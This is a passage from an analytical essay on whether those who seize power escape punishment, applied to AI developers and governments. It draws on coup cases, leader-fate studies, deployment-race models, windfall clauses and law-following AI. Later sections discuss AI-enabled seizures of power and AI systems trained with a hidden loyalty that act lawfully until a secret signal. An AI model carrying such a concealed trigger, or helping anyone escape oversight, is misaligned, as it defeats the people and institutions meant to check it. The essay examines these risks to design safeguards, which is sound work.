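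Bolsonaro may not serve the whole sentence. In 2026 Congress overrode Lula's veto of a law that changes how courts calculate sentences for attempted coups (Panho, *Voto de Moraes abre caminho para reduzir pena de Bolsonaro e presos*, 2026). By 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court had voted to uphold the law, including Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who oversaw Bolsonaro's case. Nobody yet knows how much shorter the sentence will be (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law...*, 2026). The other judges have until 15 December to vote (Petrov, *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts*, 2026).

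Bolsonaro is 71 and serving his sentence under house arrest. His son lost to Lula in the 2026 presidential election, but some Brazilians see the father as a possible candidate in 2030 if the courts let him run. Although he failed to seize power, he still had enough allies in Congress to get the law changed. Changing the law therefore takes political support, and seizing power is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it.

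### Coups that succeeded

Several officers who seized power after 2020 were still governing at the end of 2025, and some had used that power to protect themselves. Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew Mali's elected president in August 2020 and its interim president nine months later. A parliament appointed under military rule passed an amnesty for the people involved. Mali's 2023 constitution forbids prosecuting anyone for acts the amnesty covers, but it also makes coups a crime with no time limit on prosecution, which would apply to anyone who tried to overthrow Goïta. In July 2025 the same parliament gave him a five-year renewable term without an election.

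Of these cases, Guinea's most closely resembles an AI developer promising to answer for its decision later. Colonel Mamady Doumbouya seized power there in September 2021, and his government issued a charter that barred him and other members of the junta from standing in the elections that would end military rule. The new constitution that voters approved in September 2025 left out the ban. Doumbouya won the presidency three months later with about 87% of the vote, while his main rivals were in exile or could not stand. He had made the promise when he needed support and could drop it once he controlled the process for replacing the charter.

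Myanmar's generals arranged legal protection for themselves before their coup in February 2021. The constitution they wrote in 2008 bars legal action over "legitimate" measures that officials take during a state of emergency, and the army declared an emergency on the day of the coup. This provision does not bind courts abroad, and in November 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court requested an arrest warrant for the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, over the earlier persecution of the Rohingya minority rather than over the coup.

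Leaders who seize power do not always keep it. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, but a more junior officer, Ibrahim Traoré, overthrew him eight months later, and Damiba fled to Togo. It is too early to know whether the others have escaped for good.

### The trial of Chun Doo-hwan

South Korea tried an earlier ruler whose coup had succeeded. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in December 1979, and the following May his troops killed many protesters in the city of Gwangju. He was president until 1988, when his friend and fellow plotter Roh Tae-woo succeeded him. Prosecutors who had served under both men at first refused to charge them. Their position became famous as "A successful coup cannot be punished", according to Daum News' *Sentenced to death and prison but ultimately walking free* (2023).

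The prosecutors were wrong about that. In December 1995 parliament passed a special law that excluded Chun and Roh's time in power from the time limit for prosecution. Critics called the law retroactive, but the Constitutional Court upheld it, as Lee explains in *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre*. Five of the nine judges objected to at least part of it, one fewer than the six needed to strike it down. A court sentenced Chun to death in August 1996, an appeals court reduced the sentence to life, and the Supreme Court confirmed the life sentence in April 1997.

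President Kim Young-sam pardoned both men that December, at the president-elect's suggestion. Chun had spent about two years in custody and had paid roughly half of the more than 200 billion won the court had ordered him to repay. He never paid the rest and lived comfortably until he died at 90.

Chun's conviction is strong evidence against the claim that success puts a ruler permanently beyond review. It is weaker evidence that the prospect of review deters anyone. Chun was arrested sixteen years after his coup and served only two years, while Yoon was arrested six weeks after his failed attempt. The precedent did not stop Yoon, although it may have made some of his soldiers more reluctant to obey.

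### How leaders fared in the year after losing office

Individual cases cannot show how often rulers escape punishment. The best-known attempt to measure this is a dataset called Archigos, which lists the person who actually governed each of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, explains how the dataset codes the way each leader gained and lost power, and what happened to that leader in the following year: exile, imprisonment, death or no punishment.

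About 75% of leaders went unpunished. But of those whom domestic opponents removed irregularly, usually by force, only about 20% went unpunished, and 43% went into exile. A related paper, *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), found that 8% of leaders who left office under their country's normal rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

Leaders who came to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of an irregular exit is 15% for a leader who took office under the rules and 45% for one who did not. If punishment depends only on how a leader leaves, the chance of being punished is about 19% for the leader who followed the rules and about 40% for the one who did not. A successful coup could therefore be dangerous for the person who leads it.

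That is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which winners are safe, but it doesn't show that anyone reviews what they did. Goemans explains that the leaders of a new coup have a reason to banish, jail or kill their predecessor, who might otherwise return to power. This would be true even if the predecessor had governed well. Fear of such rivals gives a ruler reason to purge the army but little reason to respect the law.

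Exile also accounts for more than half of punishments after irregular exits, and it can be comfortable. *I'll Be Back?*, a study of exiled leaders and political instability, describes exile as a "golden parachute" that can persuade violent or unpopular rulers to leave.

Most failed plotters do not appear in the data because they never governed, so the data do not allow a direct comparison of winners with losers. Rulers who died in office have no recorded fate, so the percentages leave out some of the most complete successes. Francisco Franco, for example, won a civil war after a military revolt, ruled Spain for 36 years and died in office in 1975.

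The one-year limit also leaves out late trials. Goemans and his colleagues chose it so that they could attribute a punishment to what the leader had done in office. By their rule, Kenan Evren counts as unpunished, because prosecutors charged him more than twenty years after he left the presidency. Bolsonaro would too, since his house arrest began two and a half years after he left office.

### Rulers who wrote the constitution they left under

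Some rulers give up power safely because they have already set the rules for their successors. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied dictators who gave way to democracies between 1875 and 2004. Those who could impose a constitution that remained in force after they left were less likely to be severely punished.

People's fear of a strong dictator might allow him both to impose a constitution and to avoid prison. In that case the constitution itself might protect nobody. Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are factors assumed to affect punishment only by affecting who writes the constitution. The result held, though the method is only as good as that assumption.

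According to Albertus and Menaldo's later book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, some such constitutions grant immunity outright, while others protect the old elite less directly, through appointed legislators, a favourable electoral system, or a requirement that large majorities approve any change. More than two thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under a constitution written by the outgoing regime.

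Augusto Pinochet's power in Chile protected him from prosecution for years, but not permanently. He lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and handed over the presidency in 1990, but his own constitution let him command the army until 1998 and then become a senator for life. That October, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain held him for about sixteen months before sending him home because of his health. Chilean courts then removed his immunity, and he died in 2006 with cases pending and no conviction.

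These findings support the argument's second premise because they suggest that former rulers benefit from rules they made while in power. They also show that a winner can stay protected after losing power. A dominant AI developer that helped draft the law on AI liability could benefit from it long after competitors had overtaken the company.

### Whether trials deter later abuse

Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink (2010), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, asked whether prosecuting officials makes their successors behave better. They recorded when courts prosecuted officials for human rights abuses in 100 countries that had moved towards democracy, emerged from civil war or become new states, and compared this with how much each government used torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and unlawful killing.

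Countries with more years of prosecutions became less repressive, after controlling for factors such as democracy, wealth and war. Prosecutions in neighbouring countries also seemed to help. Truth commissions, which investigate abuses but cannot punish anyone, were also associated with less repression, so Kim and Sikkink attribute the effect of prosecutions partly to changing norms and partly to fear of punishment.

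A government that can put its own soldiers on trial may already have been gaining control over them, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove that difference. The findings are still encouraging, but they come from countries whose old rulers had mostly lost power. They suggest that an ordinary police officer or general behaves better when he can expect to face a court. They are much weaker evidence about a ruler who expects never to leave power, the kind of ruler step 4 of the argument is about.

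### When the threat of trial becomes a reason to keep power

If courts can reach rulers only after they leave office, a greater threat of trial can make them less willing to leave. But fear of punishment is a reason to leave when leaving is less likely to end in punishment than staying. Suppose a ruler regards punishment as a loss of 100. Leaving now carries an 8% chance of punishment, as in Goemans's data, for an expected loss of 8. Trying to rule for life carries a 40% chance of removal by force, followed by punishment 80% of the time, for an expected loss of 32.

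If new courts raise the chance of punishment after a peaceful departure to 50%, the expected loss from leaving rises to 50. The expected loss from staying is still 32, so fear of punishment now gives the ruler a reason to stay.

The same courts would also discourage people from seizing power in the first place. Before the change, someone planning a coup could expect to lose only 8 by retiring later. Afterwards, their best option would be to stay for life and lose 32, which makes a coup less attractive. The new courts could therefore lead to fewer seizures of power but longer rule by those who seized it anyway. If AI could make such rule permanent, the reduction in seizures would not be worth it.

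Hein Goemans, one of the creators of Archigos, found a similar effect in wartime. *Which Way Out?* summarizes his earlier work on why leaders continued the First World War for four years. He found that what leaders expected to happen to them after losing office could explain this, but their chance of losing office could not. German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing.

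Goemans's explanation is that these leaders could expect revolution, and possibly exile or death, after even a moderate defeat. A disastrous defeat would be little worse for them personally, so it made sense to risk one for a small chance of victory. A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses only an election, and a dictator with enough force to suppress any opposition may survive a moderate defeat, so leaders between these extremes had the most reason to go on fighting. The Kaiser ended the war in exile in the Netherlands, and the Bolsheviks shot the Tsar.

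Goemans and colleagues contrast such rulers with Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister who resigned in 2002 over his country's part in failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. He then took well-paid seats on company boards. Such a safe retirement is hard to defend as justice, but it gave him no reason to cling to office.

Daniel Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) tests whether international justice had closed off exile for leaders responsible for atrocities. It compares them with other leaders before and after Pinochet's arrest in 1998. The two groups went into exile at about the same rate before the arrest, but afterward the leaders responsible for atrocities were about six times less likely to do so than the others.

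Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, accepted asylum in Nigeria in August 2003, which helped to end a civil war. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison for aiding atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone. His case showed other rulers that a country that offers them asylum may later give them up.

Few leaders go into exile in any period, so the sixfold difference rests on few cases. Other things changed around 1998, including the agreement to create the International Criminal Court, though that would have made the same leaders more afraid of trial. In his book *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric argues that leaders responsible for atrocities now fight longer civil wars because they have nowhere safe to go. But he also finds that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities, much as the calculation above implies.

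Goemans and colleagues report that new democracies founded since the 1970s failed more often if the previous autocrat had been punished. Punishment may frighten the next general who is considering handing over power, or provoke the old ruler's supporters. It is equally possible that rulers are punished in violent transitions, which would have been fragile anyway. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

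### What carries over to AI developers

The perverse effect should be weaker for company heads, who can usually leave safely. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he risked his position at the company, not exile or prison, and he had a job offer from Microsoft within days. Chief executives who retire can also keep their shares. Unlike many presidents, they have no legal immunity to lose by leaving.

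A director who feared prison for the original deployment would be in a position closer to a ruler's. While in charge, he or she could use the company's lawyers, money and political contacts, and decide which records it kept. The director might have little to fear from a successor who had taken part in the decision, just as Chun had little to fear from Roh. A fine on the company would not give the director the same reason to stay, because the company would have to pay it whoever was in charge.

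The 80% rate of punishment after irregular exits probably does not apply to heads of companies at all. Armed rivals imposed most of that punishment because a living ex-ruler was a threat to them. A board that replaces a chief executive does not need to drive that person out of the country. Successfully seizing power would therefore be safer for the head of a company than for a general, because they would not face the most common punishment for later losing it.

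Leading a coup is also a crime almost everywhere, so a prosecutor who gains the power to charge a former ruler already has a charge to bring. But a reckless AI deployment may have broken no law, so its directors might not face trial even if they lost their influence.

A head of government who used AI to seize power would resemble past rulers much more closely, but would need fewer people. Soldiers in South Korea let parliament vote, and commanders in Brazil refused to support Bolsonaro. Many of the rulers who eventually faced trial had first lost the support of people like these, whom AI systems might replace. Historical rates of removal and punishment therefore probably overstate the danger to someone who seized power with such systems, though they remain a reasonable guide as long as soldiers and officials can still refuse to cooperate.

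## Commitments that could still bind after success

Mamady Doumbouya's promise not to stand for election in Guinea failed because nobody could make him keep it once he was in power. Commitments that an AI developer or a government makes before deploying a powerful system should likewise be judged by whether they would hold if the system empowered whoever made them. A measure can pass this test if it takes full effect before anyone gains that power. Otherwise, somebody must still be able to enforce it afterwards, which is much harder to arrange.

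### Controls that act before the decision

A regulator that blocks a deployment deals with the laboratory as it is before deploying. In the model of subversion discussed earlier, the laboratory had no reason to fight a fine before deployment, but could easily defeat any fine once the deployment had succeeded.

An approval covers only one decision, however. A regulator could approve the first system on condition that the laboratory submits the next one for testing, but by the time the next system is ready, the laboratory may be too powerful for anyone to enforce that condition. If a government built the system itself, the approval would have to come from a legislature or a court, because otherwise the government would be asking its own officials for permission.

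A regulator also needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments must build this capacity before they need it, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to act proportionately. They want developers to report test results to the government and submit to audits, and they want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers.

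These measures would cost developers little. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, given what is at stake.

They oppose a licensing system for now, because legislators who write rules early know too little about the technology. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home taping of music, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required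 a new law.

This is a good reason to let an agency update the technical definitions, but a weaker reason to delay giving it the power to stop a deployment. Without that power, even an agency with excellent staff would have to ask the legislature for it just when the leading developer had the most money to spend on blocking the request.

If-then rules, which Winter and Bullock mention, could help. A legislature passes such a rule now, but it takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require approval for new deployments once independent testers find that an AI system can do most of a laboratory's research. Legislators would make the hard political decision while developers were still fairly weak. But somebody would have to declare that the event had occurred, and a developer could dispute the declaration or hide the evidence.

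Stronger powers also help a government that wants to abuse them. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### Money posted before the deployment

A regulator could instead take a deposit and keep it if the developer breaks the rules. Tan calculates how large the deposit would have to be in a race between two players, each of which can deploy first or let the other go first.

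A catastrophe would do the same harm, D, to both players whichever of them caused it, so D drops out of the comparison between leading and following, as in the race described earlier. Suppose that deploying costs 10 and has a 90% chance of being safe, that D is 500, and that the winner takes the whole prize. Deploying first is then better than following once the prize is worth about 11 (10 ÷ 0.9).

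A player that counted its own expected loss from a catastrophe would not deploy until the prize was worth 67, and one that counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth 122. Tan calls the range between 11 and 67 the "suicide region". Within it, each player races to deploy, although even the one that deploys first can expect a net loss.

A liability that only the deploying player bears still affects that player's decision. It has to be twice D, or 1,000 in the example, to make that player wait until the prize is worth 122. Tan calls this the double liability rule. The liability is double because the model has two players, so a planner who also counted the losses of countries outside the race would set it higher.

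The developer has to hand over the money before deployment, because nobody could collect it after a terminal failure and a successful developer might refuse to pay. Tan suggests an account with an independent custodian, or a catastrophe bond, for which a separate legal entity holds the money. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit even if nothing went wrong, whereas ordinary liability does not cover dangerous deployments that succeed.

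Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but the formula overstates the deposit this scheme needs. It assumes that the developer pays only if the system proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance in the example. If the developer instead loses the deposit every time it deploys without a certificate, a deposit of 100 deters it as much as a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The deposit could still be impossibly large if D stands for the end of civilisation, but developers could afford it for many smaller disasters.

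A deposit can also deter deployment with a smaller sum than later punishment would require. In the earlier example, if courts could punish only recoverable failures, it would have taken a penalty of 2,970 to deter directors who were 95% sure of success. Those directors valued the gamble at 95, so a deposit of just over 95 would stop them if they were certain to lose it. But their laboratory had assets of only 50 and would have to borrow the rest, and a rule against deploying without the deposit would have little effect unless the regulator could physically stop the laboratory.

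A developer that can afford the deposit may still choose to forfeit it. Tan notes that forfeiture could be "a rational price to pay" if the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. A government could also take back its deposit from a custodian in its own territory, so the money would have to be held abroad.

Tan's second remedy gives the loser a share of the prize, which makes losing less frightening. In the example, a share of about 45% has the same effect as the double liability rule, and at 50% neither player gains anything by going first. The two remedies can work together, since liability makes reckless deployment more expensive and sharing makes it less urgent. Unlike a deposit, the loser's share comes out of the prize, so the winner has to hand it over after winning.

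### What a windfall clause would require

The best-developed plan for sharing the gains from AI is the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI developer to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) outlines a version that works like income tax brackets, with profits measured as a share of world output.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the developer gives away |
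|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a developer that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, slightly less than 10% of that profit. The small payments in the second bracket would get the developer used to paying and make it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

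O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to sign early, while windfall profits still look unlikely. Directors can then justify the promise to shareholders, because its expected cost is low and it may improve relations with employees and governments. Signing becomes expensive once a developer expects the windfall.

The sketch would do less to slow a race than Tan's model requires, because it takes a much smaller share than 45% and gives the money to good causes around the world rather than to the losing rival. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes the more basic criticism that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. The developer is also at its strongest by then.

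A developer may also renegotiate its promise before it becomes powerful. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company's shares instead. Two state attorneys general reviewed that exchange, but a private charity promised money under a windfall clause might not have such powerful backing.

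### The $10 trillion incentive to escape

O'Keefe (2022), in *Jan Leike*, published an objection that Leike, who later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, had written two years earlier. Leike argued that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. The clause's drafters might have $10 million, so their contract would have to withstand an opponent with a million times their budget.

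Leike doubted that any court had ever heard a case where one side outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one. His example was the libel suit McDonald's brought in 1990 against two campaigners over a leaflet. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years, while the company reportedly spent several million. The judge upheld some of their criticisms, but they lost and had to pay damages. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that they had not had a fair trial, because they had received no legal aid against a much richer opponent.

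The figure of $10 trillion is too high for the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. If world output were $110 trillion, a firm that made $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion under their brackets. It would have no reason to spend more than that on avoiding payment, though it could still outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one.

There are several good replies to Leike. Once excellent lawyers have studied all the evidence, another billion dollars will not improve the argument much. The contract can also name one or a few recipients, who are much easier to organise than millions of people with small claims. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to pay the recipients' legal costs and give them access to any AI that would help the developer in court. Governments whose citizens stood to benefit might join in.

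These replies work best if the dispute stays in court. Even if spending more on lawyers would not help a developer, it could still spend the money on lobbying or campaign advertisements for a law that cancelled the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that such a firm might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They think the clause would reduce that danger slightly by making the firm less rich, but could not remove it.

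### Weak remedies and the case for shares

Even an honest court might be unable to enforce the clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a study of how the clause would work in English law, warns that a lack of adequate remedies could make it practically unenforceable.

Suppose a developer sells its technology to a company not bound by the clause, a year before the technology's value is clear. The charity that should have received the windfall sues for damages. An English court would estimate the charity's chance of receiving the money, but would ignore a chance it considered too speculative. A judge might find it absurd that a software company would soon earn 1% of world output, even shortly before it happened.

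The court could instead order the developer to keep its promise. But English courts usually do this only when damages would be inadequate, and they will not force a developer to break a contract with a buyer who acted honestly. Breaking the promise might therefore cost the developer much less than keeping it.

Once the profits have arrived, the charity's legal position improves, because it can prove that a developer refusing to pay owes a definite sum. But the developer also has the most power to resist a judgment at that point.

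Better drafting would solve some of these problems. The parties could agree to have a panel of experts, not a judge, value any loss, although the developer would want sceptics on the panel. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also recommends stating the clause's purpose at the start and explicitly banning the obvious ways to escape it, because English courts tend to read general duties of good faith narrowly. The paper identifies some risk that British competition law would make the clause void if rival developers publicly urged each other to sign. A developer that succeeded might use this argument to avoid its commitment.

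Shares are probably a better basis for the clause than cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares if the recipient could not buy them elsewhere. If the charity already holds the shares, the winner would have to take the charity's property to back out, instead of just refusing to pay.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that turn into shares only after a windfall, but a winner could refuse to convert them. Their proposal would also let the developer keep raising money by selling new shares with a prior claim on the profits. The developer could use the same power to leave the charity with very little, and the charity could not block the sale because its shares would carry no vote.

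### Whether developers would sign, and whether they would pay

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when firms would join a windfall clause. In the model, each firm decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

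In one modeled case, two firms each regard losing to the other as half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause committing them to donate their winnings, the model gives a 23% chance of disaster, and each firm can expect a result worth 58 on a scale where winning safely is worth 100. If both firms pledge all their winnings to good causes, neither has a reason to hurry and the risk disappears. Each gains from the agreement as long as it values the donations at more than 58.

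When there are more firms or they are more hostile to each other, the race becomes more dangerous and firms have more to gain by joining the clause, so they would sign even if they cared less about the good causes. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to leave the clause during the race, after learning who was ahead.

This is encouraging evidence that competitors would sign, but it gives little reason to expect the winner to pay. A winner who valued the donations at 60 would get 60 by keeping the promise and 100 by breaking it, because the danger would have passed. If its rivals foresaw this, they would race as hard as before. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings, but their calculations assume that the winner makes the donations.

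### Keeping rivals and courts strong

A promise to pay is enforceable only if someone can collect, so some proposals try to keep the winner from getting too far ahead of everyone else. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell the models they use internally to anyone. This would help rivals catch up and let police or regulators protect themselves with the leader's best system.

The company might comply in name only, by charging an enormous price or delaying the sale. If capabilities doubled every two weeks, as in the earlier illustration, a four-week delay would leave buyers with a system a quarter as capable as the company's own.

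Selling every model could also be dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock point out that releasing such a model without warning might have done serious harm. A safer version of Cotra's rule would give public bodies and vetted companies access first, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify.

Cotra also recognises that closer competition leaves developers less time for safety work. The model Bova and colleagues use shows how strong this effect could be. If a firm regards losing as half as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.4 on the model's scale makes it careful enough to have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. With half that lead, the chance falls to 40%.

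Letting rivals see each other's progress has a similar drawback. Tan expects it to calm a race while everyone is far from the finish, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. But near the end, a player that sees its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Strengthening courts and legislatures would avoid much of this tension, because they are not in the race. A judge with access to a strong AI system could have it search millions of documents or check a developer's account of its own tests. But if the court rented the system from the defendant, the defendant could withdraw or tamper with it. The court would need a copy on computers it controlled, and staff who could test it. Open-weight models could meet part of this need today, as long as being some months behind the leading models did not matter much.

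Foreign courts are useful against a company that controls politics at home. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that the windfall clause assign disputes to courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement. Those courts can seize only assets within their reach, so the company would need to have valuable property abroad before it succeeded.

A foreign court has less power over a government, because the law of most countries protects another state's property from seizure. Political leaders can go further than courts, as Western governments did when they froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia could not get the money back despite having nuclear weapons, although losing access to it did not stop the war. Freezing property held abroad can therefore be a real sanction, but a government that planned to seize power with AI could bring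 its money home first.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The companies would need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do something different.

Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars developed this idea at length in *Law-Following AI* (2025). O'Keefe has said that Leike's objection to the windfall clause helped inspire his thinking. The article proposes that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. The agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Programmers would not have to translate each statute into code, because today's systems can read and reason about laws.

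Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Agencies would develop tests of how reliably a system refuses such orders, and the law would ban officials from using any system that did badly on them.

A restriction trained into AI systems, if it worked, would probably still bind a ruler after success. A ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would meet the same refusal that Jair Bolsonaro met from his commanders. The ruler could try to have the systems retrained, but would need willing engineers or another AI system without the restriction.

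But an AI system trained to follow the law would also follow bad laws. It might, for example, have respected both of Alberto Fujimori's amnesties for a death squad. To prevent this, its training would have to give constitutional limits priority over new statutes, but a ruler might then rewrite the constitution.

The law can also be unclear. Courts took months to rule on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a military AI system could not have waited for a ruling. It would have needed a rule about whose interpretation to follow. If it followed the executive's, the restriction would only weakly constrain a head of government. The restriction also would not prevent a reckless gamble that was legal.

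Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both of her rules. Inspectors would have to examine how the company trained the system, not just test its answers, because a system with a hidden loyalty could behave lawfully until it received a secret signal. They would then have to confirm that the version in use was the one they had examined. For military systems, they would need access that even the developer may lack, as Anthropic lacked it at the Pentagon.

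The choice of inspector depends on who might win. An auditor who reports to the company's own board, as under the White House accord, is a poor check on the company. A government agency would be better, unless the head of government is the danger. The legislature, the courts and an allied country could each appoint inspectors, so that a winner would have to deceive or remove all of them. The inspectors would need to start work before AI systems ran the police and the army.

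The table applies the test to each measure. A company's best way out is often secrecy, whereas a government can usually change the rules.

| Measure | What it needs in advance | How it fails if a company wins | How it fails if a government wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a deployment | Expert staff and a law already in force | The company deploys in secret, or outgrows the regulator before its next system | The government exempts itself |
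| Posted collateral | Independent safety tests and a custodian the developer cannot control | The company accepts the loss as the price of winning | The government takes the deposit back, unless it is abroad |
| Windfall clause | A signed contract and a few well-funded recipients, preferably already holding shares | The company moves its profits, outspends the recipients or gets the law changed | The government cancels the contract or keeps the money |
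| Sale of internal models | Inspectors who know which models the company uses | The company hides its best model or sells it too late | The government keeps its own models secret |
| Foreign courts | Valuable property abroad | The company moves its property home and gives up the foreign market | The government claims immunity or threatens retaliation |
| Strong AI for courts and legislatures | Copies on their own computers and staff to test them | The company withholds newer models | The government cuts off their money or access |
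| Law-following AI | Inspection of training and of the systems in use | The company trains in a hidden loyalty | The government changes the law or has the systems retrained |
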